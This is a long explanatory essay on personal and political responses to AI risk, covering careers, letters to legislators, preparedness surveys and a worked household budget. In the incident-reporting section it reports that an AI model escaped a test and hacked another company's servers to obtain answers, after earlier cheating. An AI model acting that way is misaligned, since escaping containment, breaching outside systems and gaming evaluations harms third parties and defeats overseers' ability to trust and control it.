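Changing jobs is the most demanding way to help, but it could also reduce the risk the most. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* lists paths in policy, technical research, security, hardware and building up the field, and the AI Futures Project adds journalism, management and office operations. If the employer would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, the new recruit contributes only the difference between them. Unusual skills, such as long experience of government or of securing computer networks, are therefore especially valuable.

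People considering a career change can often try the work before leaving their current job for good. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes that are free, cover costs or pay a stipend. Most don't require a doctorate or previous machine learning publications. Applications open only briefly, once or twice a year, and many for this winter's programmes had closed by October. Registering interest for the next round takes a few minutes.

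### When helping could do harm

People disagree about which laws would reduce the danger, so a letter can also help to pass a bad one. Suppose a law has a chance q of doing good worth G, and otherwise does harm worth H. The expected value of a letter supporting it, before subtracting the writer's time, is

p × [q × G − (1 − q) × H]

which is above zero only if

q > H / (G + H)

The chance p of deciding the vote cancels out because it scales the possible harm and the possible good by the same proportion, so a small chance of making a difference is no excuse for supporting a law carelessly. If the possible harm is as large as the possible good, the writer needs to be more than 50 percent sure that the law would help. Someone who is 55 percent sure can still write, but the expected benefit of the letter is only a tenth of what it would be if they were certain. If the harm could be three times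 as large as the good, they need to be more than 75 percent sure.

Whether writing is low-regret depends on the same point. In almost every future, the writer can regret only the half hour it takes. But in the rare future where the letter decides the vote, a writer who backed a bad law would regret it enormously. The low-regret test therefore has to apply to what the letter asks for.

Slowing AI down is the most disputed request. One drawback is that it would delay AI's benefits. Suppose AI will eventually allow doctors to prevent half of the world's roughly 62 million deaths a year, and a law delays this by a year. The delay would result in 31 million deaths, as many as the world would prevent on average by lowering the chance of extinction by 0.38 percentage points. Soares, who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 50 percent, could easily believe that a year of extra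 safety work would lower it by that much. Someone who puts it at 0.1 percent should oppose the delay even if it removed the danger completely. The reduction needed to justify a delay is smaller for people who also count future generations, and larger for those who expect AI to bring other large benefits.

The other main objection is that a slowdown might let less careful developers take the lead. Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, complains that men at the top of the industry accept that the threat is real, argue that they must race because China might get there first, and then call for someone to slow everything down, sometimes all in one interview. These positions are less contradictory than they sound, because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. Its staff can sensibly keep going while asking for rules that bind everyone. In July 2026,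 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international cooperation on the pace at which AI improves itself (Tang, 2026, *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*).

Wiblin replies that if China also came to see the race as too dangerous, a treaty would be in both countries' interests. It might be enforceable, since advanced AI needs chips from a handful of factories and runs in enormous buildings at known locations. If China disagreed, Wiblin thinks the United States could share evidence of the danger, offer concessions, make threats or, as a last resort, sabotage Chinese projects. Sharing evidence and offering concessions would do little harm if they failed. Threats and sabotage between nuclear powers could be disastrous, so a plan that depends on them is far from low-regret.

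Campaigns that warn how powerful AI will become may also do damage by encouraging governments and investors to pursue it. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly out of concern for safety, and its release of ChatGPT later set off a commercial race. Warnings may also fail if they come to sound partisan. Magee describes Adam Berinsky's experiments on a false rumour that Barack Obama's health law would create "death panels". Reading the rumour lowered support for the law from 51 to 42 percent. Support was 48 percent among people who also read a correction from a Republican, but only 37 percent among those who read one from a Democrat.

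Even the AI Futures Project, which thinks humanity may have very little time left, tells readers not to take extreme, uncooperative action or do anything that seems very bad by common-sense ethics. Threatening an engineer or damaging a data centre would hurt people directly and make it easier to dismiss everyone else who is worried about AI.

### Requests that suit several views

Someone who is unsure which view of AI is right can look for a request that people on most sides of the debate would support, or at least tolerate. The table gives a rough judgement of how people with different concerns would see four requests.

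| Request | Catastrophe is likely | Hacking and misuse are the main danger | AI's benefits matter most | The lead over China matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report serious incidents | Useful but too weak alone | Useful | Small cost | Small cost if details stay confidential |
| Outside evaluators must test models | Useful | Useful | Some delay | Some risk of leaks |
| Regulators can block dangerous models | Very useful | Useful | Could block good models | Could slow American companies |
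| A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Very useful if other countries join | More than necessary | Very large cost | Very large cost unless China joins |

Design It For Us' *Tell Congress* campaign calls for safety standards, auditors based inside AI companies, outside evaluators, and a regulator that could block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026 to bring about the ban and the pause. Food & Water Watch's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence* offers a form letter supporting the bill. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the bill would cover systems people already use.

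Anyone who uses a form letter should read it before sending it, because congressional staff who notice mistakes will know that the sender gave it little thought. Food & Water Watch's letter twice misspells Anthropic's name and asks members of Congress to support a bill "to be introduced soon", although according to the page above it, Sanders and Casar have already introduced the bill.

Incident reporting has the widest appeal of the four. Tang describes how an OpenAI model escaped from a test in the summer of 2026 and hacked into another AI company's servers to find the answers. OpenAI admitted in its report that models had cheated before, but the public learned of it only because this time the model had harmed an outside company. People who fear a catastrophe want to know about such events while they are still small. People who think the danger is exaggerated should want the records too,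 because a long run of trivial incidents would support their case.

Incident reporting has good precedents. American pilots have reported their own mistakes and near misses to a confidential system at NASA since 1976, and airlines have used the reports to make flying safer. A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Reporting also has drawbacks. It takes up staff time, and a carelessly run system could reveal a weakness to hackers before anyone has fixed it.

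Outside evaluation is nearly as easy to defend, and the industry has partly accepted it. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to keep external evaluators permanently on site. A law requiring outside evaluation would change less at those two companies than at their competitors, but it would stop them from dropping the promise when it became inconvenient.

A report of a serious incident can trigger stronger action, and Wiblin expects future incidents to raise public concern suddenly. But asking only for incident reports may seem much too timid to someone who expects a takeover within three years, as Christiano fears, and it could do harm if politicians passed a reporting law and felt they had dealt with the problem. A letter can ask for both reporting and stronger action, for example by urging a representative to support compulsory reporting within 15 days and to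 say now what kind of incident would justify a pause.

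## Which worthwhile steps most people leave undone

A step is neglected only if it is worth the time, money and effort for most people, few of them have taken it, and the others have no good reason not to take it. The fact that few people will ever write to a politician about AI doesn't by itself mean that more should. Very few people own a nuclear shelter either, and most of the rest are right not to buy one.

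The share of the population missing out on a worthwhile step is

w × (1 − t) × (1 − g)

where w is the share of people for whom the step is worth its cost, t is its take-up among them, and g is the share of the remainder who have a good reason not to act. If a step is worthwhile for 90 percent of people, half of them have taken it and a third of the others have a good reason not to, 30 percent of the population is missing out. The formula doesn't measure how much each person loses, so a small gap can matter more than a large one. In Britain, 78 percent of adults say they have a smoke detector, but only 65 percent of those had tested one in the past month, so only about half of all adults have a detector they know works.

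The hardest figure to find is g. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* asked 10,791 adults between February and May what might stop them from preparing further for emergencies. Lack of money was the most common answer, at 29 percent, and 18 percent said they lacked space. Both can be good reasons. A family that struggles to pay for heating isn't wrong to avoid spending £113 on supplies. In the United States, NLIHC's *Socioeconomically Disadvantaged Households Are Less Prepared for Disasters* (2024) reports that households below the poverty line are less prepared than others. Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, allowed for this when he launched the Be Ready campaign, saying that "those who can follow this advice should".

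Distrust can be a good reason to leave a step undone too, but it depends on the step. Civil Service World's *Survey shows low public confidence in government’s crisis capabilities* reports that, of 2,000 British adults surveyed, 52 percent would not trust the government to be open about what it was doing in a crisis, and only 36 percent expected government support afterwards. Someone who expects no help has more reason to store water, though a person who distrusts an unfamiliar banking app may be right to leave it alone.

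Other common reasons are weaker. A quarter of people in the Cabinet Office survey didn't want to throw away out-of-date products, which they could avoid by eating the food before it expires and replacing it. Another 23 percent didn't know enough about what to do, and 11 percent said they had no time. Stress, which 19 percent mentioned, is harder to judge as a reason because worry is a real drawback, but filling some bottles with water takes only a few minutes.

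### How many people have taken each step

The Cabinet Office survey has the newest British figures for supplies. For the United States, FEMA's *2023 National Household Survey on Disaster Preparedness* (2024) covers February and March 2023. Risk and Resilience Hub's *Are Americans Prepared for Disasters?* summarises the answers of more than 7,600 people. Which? (2020) asked whether people held all their current accounts with one provider. The savings figure comes from the Federal Reserve's survey of more than 12,000 Americans in October 2024.

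| Step | Take-up | Who and when |
|---|---|---|
| Three days' food that needs no cooking | 60% | UK, early 2026 |
| A battery, solar or wind-up torch | 53% | UK, early 2026 |
| A battery, solar or wind-up radio | 23% | UK, early 2026 |
| Three days' bottled water, counted in litres | 4% | UK, early 2026 |
| A household emergency plan | 14% | UK, early 2026 |
| Emergency supplies assembled or updated in the past year | 48% | US, early 2023 |
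| Two-step login on at least one important account | 49% | UK, early 2026 |
| Current accounts with more than one provider | About 23% | UK, January 2020 |
| Three months' expenses in savings | 55% | US, October 2024 |
| An offline copy of important files | No figure | |
| Contacting a representative about AI | No figure | |

The share of people with enough water depends heavily on the question. When the Cabinet Office asked whether people had enough bottled water for three days, 37 percent said yes. When it asked how many litres they had and divided by household size, only 4 percent had enough. The second figure may be too low, because it leaves out tap water stored in clean bottles and the other drinks that 40 percent of people said would last them three days. But few people seem to have measured what their household would need. The survey ended five months before Be Ready began, so take-up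 may have risen since.

Cash is similar. In the Cabinet Office survey, 60 percent had at least £10 per person at home. But The Independent's *Households stash cash, torches and tinned goods in case of ‘emergency’* (2026) describes a March survey in which only 17 percent kept emergency cash. The Cabinet Office figure includes money that happens to be in a wallet, and £10 per person would not buy three days' essentials.

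Estimates for account security conflict more seriously. The FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) reports that 77 percent of British respondents had a passkey on at least some accounts, while 49 percent told the Cabinet Office they used two-step login. The FIDO Alliance is an industry body that promotes passkeys. Its survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries covered only people who regularly log in to online services, and some respondents may have mistaken unlocking an app with a fingerprint for using a passkey. The Cabinet Office figure may also be too low, because some people with passkeys may not think of them as two-step login. Neither survey shows how many people have protected their main email account, the most important one to protect.

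Many people who leave their accounts unprotected already know what to do. Dobrontei (2026) surveyed 5,000 people in five countries for *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2026-2027*. Fourteen percent knew how to use an extra login check but didn't, and another 7 percent had stopped using one. A fifth knew how to install updates but didn't. In the United States, nearly one in four bank customers had taken no steps to protect their accounts, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Survey finds many bank customers not protecting accounts* (2025).

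A second bank account may be more common than it was in 2020. Finder, a comparison site, reports that 53 percent of British adults have at least two personal accounts, but that figure would include people with two accounts at the same bank. Savings are unevenly spread. In a 2024 survey by Britain's financial regulator, one adult in ten had no cash savings and another 21 percent had less than £1,000.

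It is unclear how many people keep offline backups. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *What's Wrong With Cybersecurity Behaviors and Attitudes?* reports that fewer people are backing up their data, but it gives no rate and doesn't distinguish cloud copies from unplugged drives. No national survey seems to have measured how many people have contacted a representative about AI. In a 2018 Pew survey, about 23 percent of Americans said they had contacted an elected official about any subject in the past year, so the share who have done so about AI is probably much smaller.

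### How afraid of AI people are

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) contrasts people's inaction with an October 2025 poll in which 53 percent of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity. The original results, from Yahoo/YouGov (2025), suggest that figure is less reliable than it looks. The pollsters asked 1,770 adults how likely several predictions were to come true "at some point in the future". For this one, 20 percent chose "very likely" and 34 percent "somewhat likely" (53 percent combined, because of rounding). The question did not offer "not sure", an answer many people chose on other questions.

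Of the same people, 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24 percent must have thought both likely, though the two are hard to reconcile. Many were probably reacting to each statement in the list separately instead of reporting a settled forecast.

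Other wordings give different results. YouGov found that 41 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that some technology would end the human race. In September 2026, after well-known AI researchers had warned of extinction, a POLITICO poll of 2,064 Americans found that 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk of AI someday destroying humanity, though only 37 percent called the risk significant or almost certain. Americans agree more about speed. In May 2026, 71 percent told YouGov (2026) that AI development was moving too fast.

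SmarterArticles notes that AI was not among the 16 national worries listed in a March 2026 Gallup poll. It also notes that only about 300 people joined a London march that February, which the organisers called the largest AI safety protest so far. The poll is weak evidence of indifference because respondents could not choose a worry that wasn't listed. The march is better evidence, but someone who stays away from a protest might still write a letter or donate.

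Worries about fraud and outages are more relevant to household precautions. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report* (2026) found that 58 percent of Americans worry about becoming a victim of cybercrime. In the Cabinet Office survey, 42 percent of British adults thought a cyber attack on critical infrastructure was likely to affect their area within two years.

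### Why people don't act

In *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther use six biases to explain why people prepare so little for disasters: they look only a short way ahead, forget past disasters, are too optimistic, stick with what they already do, consider only part of the problem and copy others. The evidence is much better for some of these biases than for others.

Optimism is the most familiar explanation. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent feared for their own, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). These expectations could both be right, because AI could reduce the total while most workers keep their jobs. In a Yahoo/YouGov survey, 54 percent were confident that they could recognise AI-made content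 but only 21 percent were confident that other people could, which is a clearer sign of overconfidence.

People who don't prepare may still overestimate the chance of a disaster. Meyer and colleagues interviewed coastal residents as Hurricanes Isaac and Sandy approached the United States in 2012. Residents overestimated the chance that hurricane-force winds would reach their homes. But they underestimated the damage and worried more about wind than water, so they prepared for a short, windy storm instead of a flood. A later study of New Yorkers in flood-prone areas also found that many overestimated the chance of a flood but underestimated how much it would cost them.

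British adults may be similar. In the Cabinet Office survey, 35 percent thought a power cut of three days or more was likely to affect their area within two years. If "likely" means at least an even chance, they put the risk at about 29 percent a year or more, six times the family's break-even point of 4.8 percent. Such a cut might not reach every home in the area, but low odds don't explain why someone who expects one has no supplies.

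Short horizons explain this better. Suppose securing an email account takes half an hour of its owner's time, worth £7.50, and will later save him £10 on average. Suppose he also gives anything after today only 70 percent of its full weight. Doing it now seems to lose him 50p, because he counts the benefit as £7. Doing it tomorrow seems to gain him 70 percent of £2.50, or £1.75. He puts it off until tomorrow, when he makes the same calculation and puts it off again.

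Kunreuther and colleagues similarly found in American flood insurance records that homeowners typically kept a policy for only two to four years, although the risk of flooding remained. Some had moved house, but many seem to have concluded that the premiums were wasted because no flood had come. Experiencing a disaster can have the opposite effect. In a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults described by Grist (2025), those who had lived through a natural disaster were more likely to have supplies and evacuation plans.

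Other people also influence whether someone prepares. In a laboratory game that Kunreuther and Meyer ran, players could pay to strengthen imaginary homes against earthquakes. Their spending depended heavily on their neighbours' spending, and they learned little about whether the protection was worthwhile. A study of Australian homeowners linked flood insurance more closely to what people thought their friends and family expected than to how risky they thought floods were. Copying works badly for passkeys and stored water, because people can't see whether their neighbours have them. Only 17 percent of British adults had talked about preparing with an adult outside their household in the past year.

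There is less evidence that people do one thing and stop. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed the idea after finding that Illinois farmers worried about climate change tended to adapt in only one way, such as changing how they grew crops or how they sold them. A 2019 review of research on green behaviour found that encouraging one action made people slightly more likely to intend to take others but slightly less likely to do so. In FEMA's survey, however, 57 percent of Americans had taken at least three steps to prepare in the past year. Stopping after one step can be sensible if that step removes most of the risk.

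Doubt that precautions work seems to deter people more from protecting themselves online than from preparing for emergencies at home. In CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! The Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2021-2025* (2026), the share of people who felt that their data was already out there rose from 22 percent in 2023 to 34 percent in 2025. An extra login check is most useful once a thief has the password, so exposed data is a poor reason to leave an account unprotected. By contrast, 74 percent of British adults agreed that people can prepare effectively for emergencies, and 6 percent disagreed.

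Doubt is more reasonable about political action. One letter almost certainly won't decide a vote, and people who stay silent for that reason are right about the odds, though the letter may still be worth writing.

### What gets people to act

Specific plans, such as "after lunch on Sunday, I will copy the photos", can help people who already mean to act. In a 2006 review of 94 studies, the average person who made such a plan did better than about three quarters of those who hadn't. The effect was much smaller in a trial at an American company, where Katherine Milkman and colleagues sent employees reminders about free flu vaccination. About 33 percent of those whose reminder gave only the details got vaccinated, compared with 37 percent of those whose reminder also invited them to write down a date and time.

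Reminders also have modest effects. In savings trials in Bolivia, Peru and the Philippines, reminders raised the amount people saved by about 6 percent. In a trial with nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy customers, text messages raised flu vaccination by an average of 2 percentage points, from about 29 percent. But a calendar reminder takes perhaps a minute to set up, which is worth 25p if your time is worth £15 an hour. If a step is worth £50, a reminder that makes it 2 percentage points more likely is worth £1.

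Defaults have much larger effects because they work even if someone does nothing. In a trial at an Afghan phone company, employees enrolled automatically in a savings scheme were 40 percentage points more likely to contribute than those who had to sign up. Google switched on two-step login for more than 150 million users in 2021 and reported that compromises of those accounts fell by half. Other security changes may have contributed, since this was not a randomised trial. People can set some defaults for themselves, such as automatic updates or a standing order to a savings account on payday. A default amount can be wrong, though, and a family that saves automatically while its card debt grows may end up worse off.

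In the most relevant trial for household supplies, David Eisenman and colleagues randomly assigned Latino residents of Los Angeles County to either small group discussions led by community health workers or printed advice sent by post. Three months later, among those who had started without stored water, 93 percent of the discussion group said they had some, compared with 67 percent of the printed advice group. For family communication plans, the figures were 70 and 42 percent. These groups were small, and the Cabinet Office's litre count gives reason to doubt what people report about their own water. Still, the discussions may have worked partly by letting people hear what others were doing.

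Published trials probably make all these methods look better than they are. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared trials in academic journals with all the trials that two American teams ran for government agencies. The journal trials raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and the agency trials by 1.4. Much of the difference came from journals favouring striking results. The evidence for training is even weaker. The National Cybersecurity Alliance reports that 49 percent of people who had received security training set up an extra login check afterwards, but it had no untrained group for comparison.

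### The steps in order

The steps below are ranked by how many people would benefit from taking them and have no good reason for not having done so. For example, money and space don't explain most of the shortage of stored water. At least 49 percent of British adults lack three days' bottled water and cite neither reason. That minimum assumes that everyone who cited either reason lacked the water and that nobody cited both. Where we don't know how many people have taken a step, its rank is a judgement that one good survey could change.

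| Rank | Step | Worth its cost for most people? | Is take-up low? | Are the reasons for not acting weak? | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protect the main email account with a passkey or two-step login | Yes | About half have two-step login on some important account | Usually, since it is free and quick | Take-up for email itself |
| 2 | Store three days' water | Yes, if they use tap water and clean bottles | Very low for bottled water | Usually, except where space is short | Stored tap water |
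| 3 | Keep an offline copy of irreplaceable files | Yes, if they have such files | Probably | Often, but a drive costs £50 to £100 | Any take-up figure |
| 4 | Agree a family phrase for suspicious calls | Probably | Probably | Usually, since it takes ten minutes | Take-up and success rate |
| 5 | Open and fund an account at a second banking group | For many | It was in 2020 | Mixed, since some have no money to spare | A current figure for separate banks |
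| 6 | Build up several months' savings | The first £1,000 is, later thousands depend on the job | Nearly half of Americans lack three months' expenses | Often not, because many can't afford it | How many could afford to save more |
| 7 | Contact a representative about AI | Depends on the request and on concern for strangers | Almost certainly | Mixed | Any take-up figure |
| 8 | Keep a torch and three days' food | Yes | No, more than half have each | Mixed, since money is short for some | How many have both |

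## A household plan with numbers, and how plans go wrong

Even with a ranking for the whole population, each family has to decide how to use its own time and money. Maya, Daniel and their 13-year-old daughter, Iris, are an invented family in an English town. Maya works in an insurance office and Daniel is a hospital porter. They have a mortgage, £4,000 in savings and no card debt, and their employers contribute to their pensions. They will keep saving as before, and will spend up to £500 and 20 hours on the rest of the plan in the first year.

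### Ten candidate steps

The figures in the table are illustrative. The yearly cost includes time at £15 an hour, as before. The ordinary benefit includes help in storms, bank faults, everyday fraud and natural epidemics. The last column therefore shows how much AI would have to add to the yearly chance of harm for each step to be worth taking.

| Step | Cash in first year | Hours in first year | Yearly cost | Ordinary benefit | Loss avoided | Break-even |
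|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure email and other main accounts | £0 | 2 | £10 | £20 | £1,500 | 0% |
| Copy photos and documents to an unplugged drive | £60 | 1 | £27 | £30 | £600 | 0% |
| Agree a family phrase and always call back | £0 | 0.5 | £7.50 | £2.50 | £1,000 | 0.5% |
| Buy torches, a radio, a power bank and a first-aid kit | £62 | 0.5 | £20 | £22 | £200 | 0% |
| Store three days' tap water and tins | £30 | 0.5 | £7.50 | £8 | £300 | 0% |
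| Keep notes and coins at home | £110 set aside | 0 | £4.40 | £4.50 | £150 | 0% |
| Buy 60 disposable respirators | £60 | 0.5 | £13.50 | £20 | £1,000 | 0% |
| Open a second bank account | £200 moved | 1.25 | £7 | £6 | £200 | 0.5% |
| Keep up Maya's professional contacts | £0 | 10 | £150 | £120 | £2,000 | 1.5% |
| Buy a portable power station | £250 | 0.5 | £32.50 | £12.50 | £250 | 8% |

The respirators, for example, would be worth an estimated £1,000 to the family in a severe epidemic. The yearly chance of a natural one is 2 percent, so their ordinary benefit is £20 a year, which is more than they cost. A contact could save Maya £2,000 if she lost her job. Her yearly chance of losing it for reasons unconnected with AI is 4 percent, so that saving is worth £80 a year, and she values the companionship at another £40.

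### The same list under three sets of beliefs

The best-known estimates of AI risk are of little use for this plan. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists some ranging from Elon Musk's figure of about 20 percent to the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who has suggested 10 to 20 percent, says anyone giving such a number is "just making a wild guess". And none of the ten steps would help in a catastrophe that killed everyone.

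The family needs the odds of events it could live through. Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026) quotes Axios as reporting that officials at leading AI companies privately anticipate a large event, most likely a cyber attack, that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water. These officials may know things that outsiders don't, but the quoted passage gives no probability, so the next table is guesswork too.

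| Extra yearly chance of harm because of AI | Sceptic | Undecided | Expects AGI within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraud or account theft that succeeds against the family | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Several days without payments, power or water | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| Maya out of work for months | 1% | 4% | 15% |

The family should take the first seven steps, which cost £212 and take five hours, whichever of these beliefs they hold. If Maya and Daniel are undecided, they should also spend ten hours on her contacts. If they expect AGI within three years, they should open the second account on top of that, for a total of 16.25 hours. They should leave out the power station, which looks worthwhile only until they account for the torches and power bank they already have. Their beliefs about AI change how they spend about eleven hours but not what they buy.

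This agreement depends on the ordinary benefits. If the torches and other equipment were worth only £11 a year in normal times instead of £22, their break-even would be 4.5 percent, and only someone who expected AGI soon should buy the whole set. Larger decisions, such as whether Maya should retrain, depend much more on beliefs about AI, but a £500 plan doesn't cover them.

Writing to their MP has no break-even point for the household itself, but Maya and Daniel could reasonably spend half an hour on a letter asking for compulsory incident reporting, whichever of the three sets of beliefs they hold.

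### Precautions that overlap

The first table values each step as if the family took no others, which exaggerates the combined benefit of steps that protect against the same loss. For example, IBTimes UK describes Narayan's advice as a choice between a second account, emergency cash and alternative payment methods, so a family that already has one of these would gain less from adding another.

Suppose a week without their main account would cost the family £300, and that two out of three failures affect only their own bank. The rest affect several banks at once, a danger that YAC News' *AI minister suggests second bank accounts as outages hit banking* (2026) also describes.

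| Precaution | Saved if one bank fails | Saved if many fail together | Average saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at home | £150 | £150 | £150 |
| Second account | £300 | £0 | £200 |
| Both | £300 | £150 | £250 |

The separate savings from the two measures add up to £350, which is more than the family could lose. Once they have cash at home, the second account saves only another £100 on average and its ordinary benefit falls from £6 to £3, so its break-even rises from 0.5 to 4 percent. At 2 percent, the undecided couple should have just one of the two, and it hardly matters which. The couple who expect AGI soon, at 10 percent, should have both.

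John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, writes in *Have you turned into an AI Prepper?* (2026) that he bought a Jackery battery pack after reading a newspaper article about preparing for a digital calamity. On its own, the portable power station in the first table breaks even at 8 percent. But a £20 power bank already keeps the family's phones working. If the power bank reduces the loss the station would prevent from £250 to £100, the station's break-even rises to 20 percent.

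If two precautions work independently and prevent shares a and b of the same loss, together they prevent

a + b − ab

Two precautions that each prevent 60 percent of a loss would together prevent 84 percent if they work independently. Precautions that can fail for the same reason prevent less. If Maya's phone holds her passkeys, both banking apps and all her relatives' numbers, losing it could disable several precautions at once. Paper copies of the recovery codes and phone numbers would fix most of that for a few pence.

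### A renter on a low income

Suppose the same family rents a small flat, has £150 in savings and can spare £40. Securing accounts, agreeing a phrase and filling old bottles with tap water are still free. The £40 could buy a £6 torch, an £8 memory stick for the most important photos and documents, £16 of tins and ten respirators. They could buy the tins one or two at a time and build up £20 in coins gradually too.

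Borrowing to pay for a precaution makes it worse value. Putting the full £62 set of equipment on a credit card at 24 percent for a year would add about £15 to a yearly cost of £20. Having less money doesn't by itself make a precaution worse value, because a £300 loss also hurts a poor family more.

Renters also have some needs that the first list leaves out. If the flat has a prepayment meter, an extra £10 of credit would keep the power on when a card failure stops the family from topping up, and they would use the credit eventually. Landlords in England must provide smoke alarms, so if one is missing, the family can ask the landlord for it instead of buying one. An hour spent checking for unclaimed benefits might bring in more than the whole plan would save.

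### Spending caps and a stopping rule

One proposal is to spend at most about a week and a few hundred pounds on personal preparation, then go back to preventing disasters. Valuing time at £15 an hour, a 40-hour week plus £300 comes to £900. Maya and Daniel's limit comes to £800 on the same basis.

They spend far less than the cap because nothing else on the list is worth buying. The cap is still useful because they could change their estimates on a bad evening without learning anything new. If they decided that the power station would save another £500 in an outage instead of £100, its break-even would fall from 20 to 4 percent.

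Beliefs about AI can shift quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of 89 people before and after an event at Harvard University. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band, and the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. They may have heard good arguments, but people who attend such events aren't typical. Nobody needs to buy equipment immediately after changing their mind about the risk.

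A higher cap is reasonable when a household has more to lose. A 300-watt-hour battery would run a 300-watt oxygen machine for only about an hour. Someone who relies on that machine might need to spend well over £1,000 on backup power, after asking her oxygen supplier what backup it provides. People on remote farms and those caring for frail relatives may also need more than a few hundred pounds' worth of supplies. A rich family can spend more because wasting the money would hurt it less. The cap doesn't need to include insulation and other things a family would buy anyway.

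Maya and Daniel will check their supplies when the clocks change, on 28 March and 31 October 2027, and review the whole plan on the second date. They will stop when they have completed and tested the chosen steps, or when they have spent £500 or 20 hours. Until the review, they will add nothing unless one of their tripwires is triggered or their circumstances change, for example if a grandparent moves in. The unspent £288 goes into their emergency fund.

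### Signs that a plan is going wrong

A plan relies too heavily on one date if it stops making sense when that date passes. If Maya expects AGI by December 2029, she should ask what the family would live on in January 2030 if she is wrong. Ending pension contributions would fail that test, and so would taking out a loan she never expected to repay. She can also write down the date by which each prediction is supposed to come true. For example, the Tom's Guide article *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* reports a warning that such attacks could happen within a year. A year without an attack wouldn't prove that warning wrong, but a long list of expired warnings would be a reason to give the next one less weight.

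Poor maintenance is easy to miss because a neglected kit looks the same as a working one. Suppose the drive that backs up the family's photos has a 95 percent chance of still working, the files have a 95 percent chance of opening, and there is a 90 percent chance that someone remembers the password. If these chances are independent, the family has only about an 81 percent chance of recovering the photos. A clear warning sign is that nobody remembers when they last opened a file from the drive.

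People may also feel finished after taking one step, especially if it was in the news. On the undecided couple's figures, opening a second account is worth about £3 a year after costs, even if they keep no cash at home, while securing their main accounts is worth £40. If they have opened the second account but still use the same password for their email and a shopping site, they have taken the less valuable step first.

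Fear also sells products. Palfrey guesses that the makers of battery packs and road atlases sold a lot of stock after the article appeared. He also finds it odd that so many warnings come from companies building the technology, and suspects that some of their staff want to show that their systems are as advanced as their rivals'. A software executive quoted by Moneywise says he has seen executives call their AI safety posts "investor catnip". *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) describes the private shelters of technology billionaires. These are also weak evidence of danger, since someone that rich can afford a shelter even if the chance of needing it is very small.

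The warnings may still be true. People inside AI companies may have both a financial interest and better information than anyone else. A buyer can check whether the seller gives a probability, explains what the product would prevent and allows time to think.

Worry can be a bigger burden than buying all the equipment. Reading alarming news about AI for 45 minutes a day adds up to 274 hours a year, nearly 14 times the family's time limit for the whole plan.

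### What research says about distress over AI

Therapists say they are hearing more fears about AI from clients. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) cites Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist who now discusses these fears regularly, including with clients outside the technology industry. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who read warnings of human extinction while walking home from her children's school and stopped abruptly in the street. These accounts show that some people are badly frightened, but they don't establish how many.

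Surveys mostly measure opinions about AI rather than distress. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 69 percent of American adults thought AI would weaken bonds between people. Asked to choose between two statements, 64 percent said it would undermine people's sense of purpose and 36 percent said it would help them find more. But *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online study in which most people were fairly optimistic and rejected extreme negative views. Lonelier and more anxious people tended to view AI less favourably. Loneliness may make people more pessimistic, or something else may explain both.

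*Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review by a South Korean psychiatrist, gives the fullest account of what might help with anxiety about AI. It treats this anxiety as a stress response that can worsen existing problems, not as a separate mental illness. The fears it covers include falling behind, losing a job, being watched or judged by machines, losing what makes humans distinctive, and catastrophe. In one study of 217 Romanian adults, AI-related stress accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in anxiety and 10 percent in depression. The study questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the stress came before the anxiety and depression.

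Jo acknowledges that few studies have tested treatments for anxiety about AI. The evidence for most of them comes from their use with other kinds of anxiety. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits, has the best record. A 2018 review of 41 placebo-controlled trials found that it moderately reduced symptoms of anxiety and related disorders.

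Replacing a fearful thought with a more balanced one may be harder when the fear is partly realistic. In one of Jo's examples, a patient who thinks AI will take over their job learns to think instead that AI may do some tasks but their own judgement will remain crucial. For some translators, that second thought may be false. Jo does tell clinicians to separate realistic concerns from excessive ones. Acceptance and commitment therapy may suit such cases better, because it doesn't require the patient to decide that the fear is wrong. The patient learns to recognise "I will fail because of AI" as a thought, and then do something they value anyway.

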